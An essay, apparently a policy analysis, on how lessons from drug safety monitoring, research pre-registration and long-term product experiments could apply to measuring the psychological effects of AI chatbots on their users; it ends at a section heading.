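Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia from 1999, lowers blood sugar. Regulators accepted this as evidence of benefit because high blood sugar damages the body over many years. Blood sugar was a surrogate measure, a quick measure used in place of the slower outcome that matters. People with diabetes often die of heart disease, and a drug can lower their blood sugar while harming their hearts.

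In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and estimated that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 per cent. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 3 to 98 per cent, because the trials had recorded only 158 heart attacks between them. Most of the trials were short and designed to measure blood sugar. A larger trial in 2009 found no overall increase in deaths and hospital stays from heart and circulatory disease, but about twice as much heart failure. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions in 2013.

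The lasting result was a December 2008 FDA rule that required companies to test new diabetes drugs against a fixed margin for heart risk. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If it was still above 1.3, the company had to run a trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

The two stages let a drug reach patients before the company had gathered all the evidence. Suppose the drug has no effect on the heart, and the company wants a 90 per cent chance of passing. With two equal groups, it needs about 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln M)² heart events, where M is the margin. This is about 120 events for a margin of 1.8 and about 610 for 1.3. An AI company could release a feature after ruling out a large harm, then use data from the much larger number of users after release to rule out a smaller one.

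The trials found unexpected effects that blood sugar measurements could not have shown. In 2015 a trial of empagliflozin in 7,020 patients found 38 per cent fewer deaths from heart and circulatory disease with the drug than with a placebo, although the company had designed the trial to show that the drug was no worse. Liraglutide also reduced heart problems. Saxagliptin passed the main test, but 27 per cent more of its patients went into hospital with heart failure. These required long-term studies gave some drugs a valuable new use, though a company's lawyers may see such studies only as a source of bad news.

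The rule is also a precedent for having an outside body set one margin for each outcome and apply it to every chatbot. But a margin of 1.3 would be too loose, because the hypothetical chatbot that causes 500,000 extra cases of depression has a risk ratio of only 1.1 and would pass in a large enough study. The trials were also expensive, and in 2020 the FDA withdrew the rule and proposed a broader safety assessment instead.

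### Searches of health records

The 2007 law also required the FDA to look for harms without waiting for reports. The agency built the Sentinel System, which searches insurance claims and some medical records. Insurers and other partners keep the data on their own computers, run a standard analysis and return only the combined results. For example, *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* (2026) compared strokes and bleeding among patients on different blood thinners, using claims from four national insurers and one state's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes.

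Unlike voluntary reports, Sentinel also counts the people who took a drug and came to no harm, so it can calculate the rate of an illness and compare it with the rate on another drug. This makes it suitable for studying common illnesses, such as heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib, provided that patients see a doctor who records the illness.

The FDA often can't use Sentinel to assess a safety concern about a drug. Sentinel was insufficient for 197 of the 330 concerns that the agency considered from 2016 to 2021, mainly because insurance claims lack clinical detail (Sentinel System, 2024). With later years included, the count is 333 of 579. The concerns that reviewers raised before approval are the closest thing in this system to registered predictions, and Sentinel did worst on these, proving insufficient for 165 of 187.

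The FDA reports that Sentinel has completed 784 analyses since 2016, and that they have contributed to 12 label changes, four safety communications and one withdrawal. An analysis that finds no harm is also useful, so the small number of actions doesn't necessarily mean the system performs poorly. But it suggests that active searching has added to the older methods without replacing them.

A deeper problem is that observational records can mislead researchers about a treatment's effects, as happened with hormone therapy. In the 1990s millions of American women took hormones after the menopause, and many doctors believed that they protected the heart. In the Nurses' Health Study, a large observational study, women who took hormones had about 40 per cent less coronary heart disease than women who did not. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to take either oestrogen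 with progestin or a placebo. In 2002 the researchers stopped the trial early because the harms outweighed the benefits. Each year, about 37 in every 10,000 women on hormones developed coronary heart disease, compared with 30 in every 10,000 on the placebo.

Women who chose hormones tended to be richer and healthier to begin with, so they would have had fewer heart attacks anyway. This is the usual explanation, though probably not the whole one, and *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* uses the case to show how misleading observational studies can be. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if it had come from a trial, comparing women who were just starting hormones with similar women who were not. They concluded that the remaining disagreement came largely from differences in how long the women had been past the menopause and how long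 the researchers had followed them.

The reanalysis gives AI companies another reason to follow people from their first day of use. If a treatment does most of its harm early, its established users are largely people who got through the dangerous period, and adjusting for their income and health would not make the comparison fair.

### How much of this carries over to AI?

In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) adapt five drug-safety practices to AI in healthcare: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard vocabulary, tests of causation, and published lists of known side effects. They want anyone in contact with a system to be able to report a problem, and the report to include the software version and the events that led up to the problem.

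Tests of cause are the hardest part of drug tracking to apply to a chatbot's slow effects. To test whether a drug caused a symptom, a doctor can stop the drug, see whether the symptom goes away, and perhaps start the drug again. For AI, Balendran and colleagues suggest reproducing the error and removing parts of the system one at a time. This makes sense for a program that misreads a scan, but nobody can reproduce the year in which a user lost touch with her friends. Having the user stop using the product may work better, and the trial of a two-week break from ChatGPT did roughly that.

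They would also sort side effects by frequency, as the leaflets that come with medicines do. The extra depression from the invented chatbot affects one user in 200, which a leaflet would call "uncommon". For a product with 100 million users, that is 500,000 people, so the list should give the number of people affected as well as the rate.

Rofecoxib stayed the same while it was on sale, so researchers could combine evidence from every year. This is harder to do for a chatbot that keeps changing. But software is easier to update, as Balendran and colleagues note, so an AI company can sometimes remove a harm and keep the benefit. The maker of a drug that harms the heart can warn people or withdraw the drug, but has no such option. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* (2026) recommends writing a monitoring plan before deployment that includes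 the criteria for going back to an earlier version.

Sentinel has records of who took a drug because pharmacies bill insurers for it. No independent body has a similar record of who uses which chatbot. The company that runs a chatbot can see every session, so it has a much better record of how much each person uses it than any pharmacy has of how much of a drug someone takes, but it knows little about the user's health. To do what Sentinel does, somebody would have to link the company's usage records to medical or survey data, with the users' consent. Balendran and colleagues see privacy as a harder problem for AI than for drug studies, even within hospitals, and conversations with a chatbot may be more intimate than a list of prescriptions.

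Drug companies finish their studies partly because the FDA can penalise them or take their products off the market. No regulator approves ordinary chatbots, so there is no approval to withdraw, and a voluntary scheme for AI would lack this threat. By September 2024, drug companies had completed 69 of 100 studies dating from fiscal 2018 that they had agreed to in writing but were not required to do, against 35 per cent of the required ones. This does not show that companies would do as well without the threat, because the agreed studies were probably easier, did not include the required studies of children, and were promised to an agency with power over the companies' products.

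The FDA has a power over medical devices that is closer to what the proposal needs. Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on certain devices already on sale, including those whose failure could seriously harm health and those likely to be widely used in children. The manufacturer must submit a plan within 30 days, and the FDA can usually require no more than three years of follow-up. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* notes that the agency considers its authority limited and lacks the resources to do much more surveillance. The power also covers only medical devices, so the FDA could issue such an order to a company that sells an AI system for diagnosing depression, but probably not to the maker of a general chatbot that millions of depressed people use.

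Harms from drugs are often easier to define and record than the psychological effects of AI products. Doctors broadly agree on what a heart attack is, and they record it. Drug regulators also share a standard dictionary of medical terms, so reports from different countries can be compared. There is no agreed definition of unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, and doctors seldom enter loneliness in medical records. Sentinel is already weaker on psychiatric outcomes than on physical ones. A company and a regulator will not agree about the result if they can't agree before release on how to measure it.

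*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a reporting system for AI. Like medical reporting systems, it would be better at detecting distinctive harms, such as delusions about conscious machines, than increases in common problems, such as depression or loneliness.

An AI company can observe use and set up comparisons more easily than any drug company has been able to. It sees all use of its product directly, while a drug company does not see its customers take their tablets. It can also choose a holdout group with a few lines of code, whereas the decisive comparison for rofecoxib took more than 2,500 volunteers and several years of clinic visits.

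Outsiders, though, would find it harder to check an AI company's account than a drug company's. Merck interpreted its 2000 trial favourably, but outside doctors could dispute that interpretation because the heart attacks were in a published paper, and Graham could test it against a large health insurer's records.

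## Does writing predictions down in advance make them more reliable?

Pre-registration lets outsiders compare a published result with what the researchers originally planned to measure. It seems to make reported results more trustworthy mainly when somebody checks them against the plan. There is much less reason to think that writing a forecast down makes it more accurate, but the proposal depends on this less than one might expect.

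### Heart trials before and after 2000

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published in 2000 or later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones before publication on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, which required them to name their main outcome.

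The natural explanation is that the earlier researchers could measure many things and present the most successful one as the main result. The later trials offer some support for this, since 12 of them found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one. If the later researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, about half of their trials might have looked like successes too.

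But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes over the same period. Ordinary heart care had improved by 2000, which left less room for a new treatment to help. NHLBI staff were also directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin had evidence against some rival explanations. For example, about 60 per cent of trials in both periods used a placebo, so tougher comparisons were probably not the cause. But they say their design cannot show that registration caused the decline.

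The dates in the study's list of trials are another reason for caution. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before then, two of them in 1991. Researchers registered these trials when they were already under way, so registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it came too late to influence the trials' design.

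A better test is to compare registered and unregistered studies from the same years. Wiseman and Watt (2026) report in *Study preregistration* that such comparisons have had mixed results in medicine. One found no difference between registered and unregistered trials, while others found larger reported effects in the unregistered ones.

### Does it matter who reads the plan?

Some psychology journals offer a format called a registered report, in which the journal sends the study's plan to reviewers and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

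The 96 per cent figure is hard to believe. Researchers commonly design a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect they expect. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) points out that about one study in five should then miss the effect even if every hypothesis is true. The format doesn't necessarily account for the whole gap. Researchers may choose registered reports for claims they already doubt, and the format also stops journals from rejecting a study because its results are dull.

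*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, matched 193 studies that had earned a badge or prize for registering with 193 similar unregistered studies. It excluded registered reports to isolate the effect of registration. It found no detectable difference in the share of positive results or the size of the effects, but its estimates were imprecise, so it may have missed a modest effect. The registered studies did have larger samples, with an average of 960 participants against 537, which is a benefit.

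A registry can also review plans itself. Wiseman and Watt studied one at Edinburgh University that Watt helped set up and that accepts only research on psychic abilities. Its administrators review the plan for every study that tests a hypothesis, and almost every submission has needed revision. Once testing starts, researchers can't change or withdraw the plan. The results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered studies and 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals and years.

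Psychic abilities make a good test of registration because they probably don't exist. If they don't, honest tests with the usual 5 per cent error rate should support about 5 per cent of the hypotheses. The unregistered studies supported nine times that share, and the registered studies still supported three times that share. Faulty experiments may explain part of the registered studies' excess, for instance if participants picked up ordinary clues to the right answer, and registration would not prevent this. Missing results may also explain part of it, since 15 of the 53 registered studies of this kind had not posted any.

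Unreviewed registration sometimes makes a difference. Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 sports science papers from 2024, 201 of them registered. Among papers that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 46 per cent of registered papers and 57 per cent of the others. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measurements to psychological traits, found at least one significant result in 81 per cent of registered studies and 97 per cent of unregistered ones, though only 26 studies were registered.

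| Studies compared | Positive results with registration | Positive results without |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, plan reviewed by a journal | 44% | 96% |
| Psychic research, plan reviewed by a registry | 16% | 47% |
| Brain studies | 81% | 97% |
| Sports science | 46% | 57% |
| Psychology, badge or prize for registering | About 68% | About 68% |

The gaps are widest where somebody reviewed the plan. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries work only with serious scrutiny. That is plausible, but the rows also differ in subject, in what counts as a positive result and in who chose to register. Nobody has randomly assigned researchers to have their plans reviewed.

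### A registration without a plan

Economists have a large registry of randomised trials that requires only basic information and makes a full analysis plan optional. Because the plan is optional, *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) could separate the effect of registering from the effect of planning. The study collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers in 15 leading journals. The researchers running the trials had registered 83 of them before they ended, but only 44 of those registrations included a full plan.

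By convention, economists treat a result as significant if its test statistic exceeds 1.96. If they adjust their analyses until a result is significant, there will be too many results just above that threshold and too few just below it. Brodeur and colleagues found that, among results close to the threshold, the share above it was no lower in registered papers than in unregistered ones. Among registered papers, though, that share was about 10 percentage points lower in papers with a full analysis plan than in those without one.

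However, papers with a full plan were not clearly better than papers with no registration. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers who choose to register differ from those who don't. There was also little sign that specific registrations did better than vague ones, which were common. Some researchers registered an outcome as broad as "health outcomes", and about a third of the results in registered papers were for outcomes not in the registration.

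Even if plans help, requiring them may help less, because people who volunteer a full plan are probably more careful than people who have to write one. A law requiring AI companies to register predictions would face this problem, and it would have to specify what a registration contains, or companies could comply with a few vague lines.

Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers who chose whether to register. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids that problem by testing what registration would do to results that were already deliberately manipulated. Researchers who use a language model to label their data can try different configurations until one produces the result they want. The paper proposes that they register one configuration and then have to run it on the next eligible model. Most of the manipulated results disappeared with the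 new model. AI companies would probably use language models to sort millions of conversations into categories such as "signs of dependence", so they could adopt the same rule.

### Do researchers report what they registered?

A registered outcome protects readers only if it appears in the final report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they compared the outcomes in the paper with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's researchers disclosed the change.

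Of the 67 trials, 58 (87 per cent) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy between their registered and reported outcomes. Many of these discrepancies involved secondary outcomes, so 87 per cent is not the rate of outcome switching, which means reporting a different main outcome from the one registered. The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of main outcomes and 55 per cent of secondary outcomes, and 13 trials left out at least one main outcome. On average, each paper also added more than five outcomes without disclosing that they were new.

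Other researchers have examined whether the changes made the treatments look better, which Goldacre and colleagues did not. A 2015 review that they cite found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half the trials in the studies that checked. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a more recent review, describes a similar pattern in stroke trials, where those with negative findings tended to leave out registered outcomes and those with positive findings tended to add new ones.

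The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter, although all five journals had publicly endorsed the reporting standard that the letters cited. The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that they use their own judgment about which outcomes to report.

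The team took between one and seven hours to check each trial, so an outsider could check an AI company's predictions for a product in about a day. Getting corrections published is harder. Medical journals mostly declined to publish them, even though they have reputations for rigour and no product to sell. An AI company that releases results on its own website has even less reason to publish an outsider's list of what is missing, so the registry itself should probably display the original prediction next to the reported result.

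Planned and reported outcomes also differ in studies without a randomly chosen comparison group. Researchers often judge a health policy by measuring an outcome repeatedly before and after it begins, and an AI company that has no holdout might do the same with a new feature. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* compared plans and reports for 42 such studies. Of 388 outcomes, 202 differed between the plan and the report, most often because a planned outcome was never reported. The researchers who ran the studies gave a reason for only 56 of the 202.

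### Do the results appear at all?

US law requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing. Congress passed the law in 2007, but disputes over which trials it covered lasted until the government issued a detailed rule, which took effect in 2017. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked the 4,209 trials due to report under that rule by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 64 per cent of them, and on time for 41 per cent.

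Many of the delays were short. The median time from finishing a trial to submitting results was 424 days, or 59 days late. The 1,523 trials that reported no results are the more serious failure. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each of these trials, or over $15 million a day in total, but DeVito and colleagues found no sign that regulators had taken any action.

Compliance has improved little, if at all, since then. In 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6 per cent of the trials that very probably fall under the law had no results on the registry. That March the agency sent reminders asking more than 2,200 companies and researchers to comply voluntarily.

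After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31 per cent reported on time. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, suggests that large companies do well because they have departments for meeting such requirements. The biggest AI companies could easily afford such departments, but no regulator has comparable power over them.

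### What the critics say

In 2020 Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that registration does little for a field whose theories are weak. If a theory is loose enough to have predicted either result, registering the prediction in advance doesn't improve the theory. Researchers may even be tempted to treat a registered study as good even if the idea behind it is poor.

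This criticism is persuasive for psychology but less damaging to the proposal for AI products. A psychologist usually measures loneliness in a few hundred people to learn about loneliness in general. A company that measures it in its own users mainly wants to know whether they are lonelier, and it can learn that without a good theory of why. But it needs some theory to choose what to measure, and a company that understands dependence poorly could faithfully register and measure the wrong thing.

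The other main complaint is that plans are often vague and researchers often break them. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) found that the plans for 300 registered psychology studies often lacked methodological details, and that researchers frequently departed from them without saying so. Of 134 registered sports science papers with a hypothesis, 93 had registered a different hypothesis or none at all. A study of brain-wave research found that papers matched only 60 per cent of their registered criteria. One of its researchers told The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* that registration is "not the panacea we were hoping it would be". He blames lack of time more than dishonesty, because hurried researchers may not report small changes that seem unlikely to matter.

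Defenders reply that even a plan researchers depart from is better than none. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, accepts that researchers rarely follow their plans perfectly, but argues that registration is still valuable if they document every change. Zhao and colleagues documented a change to the main analysis in their trial of a two-week break from ChatGPT, so readers could judge how much it weakened the result.

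A public plan can also let readers spot a change that the researchers have not explained. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses a paper on whether pledges reduce dishonesty. Because the plans for the paper's experiments were public, readers could see that some of the analysis choices were not in them. Much of the evidence against registration also depends on public plans, because Bennett, Goldacre and others could count departures from a plan only where researchers had published one.

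The reply works only if somebody checks. It also supports only the weaker claim that registration can catch problems, not that it prevents them. This may be enough for AI products, as long as the people checking have the time and access they need.

### Predictions about the environment

The evidence so far concerns research results. The proposal also asks companies to forecast how a product will affect millions of people outside a laboratory, which is more like forecasting the effects of a dam or a mine. Many countries require developers to publish an environmental impact statement before they build one, with predictions about matters such as water quality, noise and wildlife.

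Ralf Buckley, an Australian ecologist, published a national audit of environmental impact predictions in 1991. Australian developers had by then produced up to about 1,000 environmental impact statements, but he found adequate monitoring data for no more than about 3 per cent of them. The predictions that were numerical, important and testable had an average accuracy of 44 per cent, where 100 per cent is a perfect match with what happened. Accuracy averaged 33 per cent where the damage turned out worse than predicted and 53 per cent elsewhere.

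In the 1980s, Ronald Bisset audited four British developments and had similar trouble finding predictions he could test. The statements contained 791 predictions, of which he could check 77. He judged 57 of those (74 per cent) to be probably accurate, but the share among the other 714 may have been much higher or lower. Some were too vague to check. For others, nobody had collected suitable data, or the developers had changed the project after making the prediction.

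AI companies would have all of these problems, and their products change more often than a reservoir does. In the audited cases, the law required developers to make predictions but not to take the measurements needed to test them. Writing the predictions down did not make them accurate, and most of them can never be checked. If the developers had named a measurement and a date in each prediction, and had been required to take that measurement, Buckley could have audited hundreds of predictions instead of a few dozen.

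Forecasts about the social effects of technology have been no better. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes predictions that the internet would trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable opinion and that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions. Both were far too simple. The essay recommends identifying which features of a system make some harm more likely, instead of forecasting the overall outcome. A company could follow this advice and still register a prediction by naming one feature, such as memory, and one outcome it might affect.

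### Wrong about the direction

In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI helps experienced programmers work faster. It recruited 16 developers who knew their software projects well, had them list 246 real tasks, and randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Economics experts forecast a cut of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent. The developers actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

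These forecasters knew the work and were predicting only a short time ahead, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. A company would probably do no better at predicting how lonely its users will be in a year.

The result also went out of date quickly. METR began a new experiment with later tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. This time, developers from the original study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR thought both probably understated the benefit, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment that they did not want to do without AI. Once people rely on a product, it is harder to find a fair comparison group that will go without it. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so neither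 experiment is a good guide to their effect on programmers now.

Still, the wrong forecasts did not affect the measurements in the 2025 experiment, because METR had decided beforehand whose work it would time and how. If it had only asked the developers afterwards, it would have concluded that AI made them 20 per cent faster.

Registering a prediction also commits the company to a particular measurement, and the proposal depends on the fact that this measurement can be useful even when the prediction is badly wrong. Suppose OpenAI predicts that ChatGPT's memory will raise loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations and the study finds a rise of 0.10. The prediction was too low by a factor of five, but the public now knows how much lonelier the users became.

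In one small example, Bennett and colleagues registered a prediction that between 15 and 25 per cent of sports science papers would be pre-registered. The figure was 10 per cent, and they reported that they had been wrong. They also disclosed that they had enlarged their sample after early data showed fewer registered papers than they expected. Readers still learned from the failed forecast how rare registration is in the field.

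Fixing a measurement in advance helps only with effects that somebody thought to measure. In March 2022, OpenAI described what it had learned from offering its language model GPT-3 to outside developers. Before release, its staff had worried a good deal about disinformation campaigns. The company later stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes. It had not anticipated some of these uses, or had not expected them to be so common. They included spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

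OpenAI deserves credit for admitting this, but it gave no breakdown of the cases, so outsiders could not tell how accurate its expectations had been. It could have registered the share of cases it expected in each category, including one for "anything else". A large share in that category would have shown how much its staff had failed to foresee and where they needed to look next.

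## Can long-term effects be measured on a product that keeps changing?

A company can measure a feature's effects on people over several years even if its engineers keep rewriting the feature, but it needs a comparison group that stays comparable through the updates. It usually cannot measure the long-term effect of a single version, because nobody uses one version for that long.

### Withholding a feature from some users

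A holdout can last for years. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned some new accounts to a group that sees almost no adverts (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*). In 2022 the group made up 0.5 per cent of 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people, and they did not know they were in it.

That year the researchers, several of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, surveyed 53,166 people with and without adverts on Facebook. They offered each person a sum of money to give up Facebook for a month. Respondents knew that some of the offers were real, so answering truthfully was in their interest. The median person wanted $31.95 in the group without adverts and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

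Facebook changed a lot over those nine years, but the comparison remained fair because users had been randomly assigned to see adverts or not. However, the survey reached only people who had used Facebook in the past 30 days, so it missed anyone the adverts had driven away.

The length of a study can greatly affect its results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora that found listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of adverts as a one-month experiment would have suggested.

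A company that does not want to withhold a feature for years can stagger its release, choosing at random who gets it first. The people still waiting serve as the holdout. OpenAI could have used this method to detect any effects of ChatGPT's memory that appeared in the seven months before general release. After that, it could only have compared people who had used memory for longer with more recent users. This would have shown whether an effect was still growing, but not its total size.

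If a feature is already open to everyone, the company can randomly encourage some people to use it. Suppose 30 per cent of the people it invites to switch on memory do so, compared with 20 per cent of those it doesn't invite. The invitation has then changed what 10 people in every 100 do. If the invited group ends up 0.005 SD lonelier on average than the uninvited group, the average effect on those 10 people is 0.005 ÷ 0.10, or 0.05 SD. This calculation assumes that the invitation affects loneliness only by getting people to use memory. The result applies only to people who switch on memory because they were invited, and they may not be the people most at risk.

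### How Google measured people learning to ignore adverts

Users' reactions to a change often shift over time. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two common patterns at Microsoft. Interest in a new feature can wear off, or it can grow as people get used to the feature.

Google had a commercial reason to study such shifts. Showing more adverts brings in more clicks today, but it may also teach people to ignore adverts. An ordinary experiment, which shows more adverts to one group, mixes these two effects together. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain how they separated them:

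1. Before the experiment, both groups see the same adverts, so that the researchers can check that the groups behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees more adverts than the other.
3. Both groups then go back to seeing the same adverts. If they still click at different rates, the difference must come from what people learned during those three months.

The drawback is that this method gives a result only at the end. To track users' learning as it happened, the researchers added another group that saw more adverts, but they picked its members afresh each day from users who otherwise saw the usual number. On any given day, both groups saw the same kind of page, but only the long-term group had months of experience with it, so the difference between their click rates showed how much that group had learned so far.

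Across ten changes to Google's adverts, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The effect after t days on such a curve is E(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where E is the final effect and τ sets the speed. If τ were 60 days (an invented figure), a one-month test would capture 39 per cent of the final effect and a three-month test 78 per cent. Loneliness may not follow this pattern, but a company could find out by measuring it several times during the year.

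Google acted on the results by changing how it ranks adverts in 2011 and by cutting the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes later experiments at LinkedIn on how members' behaviour changes with the amount of advertising. So large companies are able and willing to measure slow changes in their users when those changes affect revenue. Google's financial interest matched its users' interest, though, because annoying people with bad adverts eventually costs it money. Lonelier users may be more loyal customers of a chatbot, and the company would then have less reason to measure whether its product makes people lonelier.

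Returning both groups to identical conditions is the most useful part of the method for AI. To find out whether a year with an assistant weakens people's writing, a company could ask both groups to write something without it, as the school mathematics experiment in Turkey did with its final exam. The group that changes daily is useful in fewer cases. It would work for testing a chatbot's tone but not its memory, since a person who has the memory feature for a single day has nothing stored in it.

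### Paying people to stop, following them, and simulating them

Outside researchers can rarely withhold a feature, but they can pay people to give up a product. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. The study recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern University. The control group also deactivated its accounts for one week, so that the act of deactivating would not create a difference between the groups. Zhao and colleagues used the same approach in their trial of a break from ChatGPT. They argue that such trials will become more necessary as people who have never used AI become harder to find.

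Quitting a product may not reverse the effects of having used it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the language app Duolingo. If long-time users stopped for a week, they would lose almost none of their fluency, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a short trial of quitting could make smoking look healthy. Similarly, a chatbot may have done harm over three years of use even if two weeks without it changes nothing.

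Panels, which survey the same users repeatedly, are cheaper and can run for years. The year-long survey of Character.AI users was a panel. Panels can show how many people become heavy users and whether they stay that way, but not whether the chatbot changed them. A company could solve this by running the panel inside a holdout experiment.

Simulated users are the only option that gives results before release. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues tested six models with simulated users aged 3 to 29. Each of the 432 simulated relationships lasted 30 days and received a daily safety score from 0 to 4. Over the full 30 days, between 37.5 and 55.6 per cent of relationships, depending on the model, had an average score at least as high as their score on day one. The researchers conclude that short tests underestimate the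 risks and that a simulation should last about 20 days.

This measure is weak evidence for that conclusion. The share is 100 per cent on day one by definition, and it could fall to about half even if the chatbots never got worse. If scores only vary from day to day, about half of the relationships will start with a score above their own average, and their running average will then drop below that starting score. The average score on each day would be a better test. Simulations can still help the company learn how a chatbot behaves in a long relationship, so that it knows which outcomes to measure in real people.

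### How many people does a study need?

For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, with a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance). With n people per group, setting the effect d, in SD, equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

The last column of the table assumes that 37 per cent of recruits stay to the end, as in the year-long survey of Character.AI users.

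| True effect | Finishers needed per group | Recruits needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 174 | 470 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 4,200 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 17,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,250 | 106,000 |

Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. Researchers can reduce that number by adjusting for each person's starting score. If loneliness at the start has a correlation of 0.7 with loneliness a year later, this roughly halves the number of finishers needed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which requires about 70 per cent more people. The encouragement design needs the most people, because only some respond to the invitation. In the example above, an effect of 0.05 SD on those who respond becomes 0.005 SD across the whole group, and detecting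 that takes 628,000 finishers per group.

Confirming that an effect is small also takes more people than the table suggests. If memory really raises loneliness by 0.02 SD, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 SD needs about 13,700 finishers per group for an 80 per cent chance of success. The 50,000 in the invented registration would be more than enough.

A university can afford to look for an effect of 0.10 SD over a few weeks or, with a large grant, 0.05 SD by survey. It could not easily pay people to give up AI for a year, because paying 6,280 people the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered would cost about $13 million. A company with 100 million users could place 0.5 per cent of them, or 500,000 people, in a holdout without paying them to abstain. It could then detect an effect of 0.02 SD if 8 per cent of the holdout, and an equal number of people outside it, answered the final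 survey.

A small start-up that surveys 1,000 people in each group cannot detect effects much smaller than 0.13 SD, so it should not be expected to answer the same question as OpenAI. But it could pool its users with those of similar products or register a prediction only about larger effects.

### What can go wrong during the year

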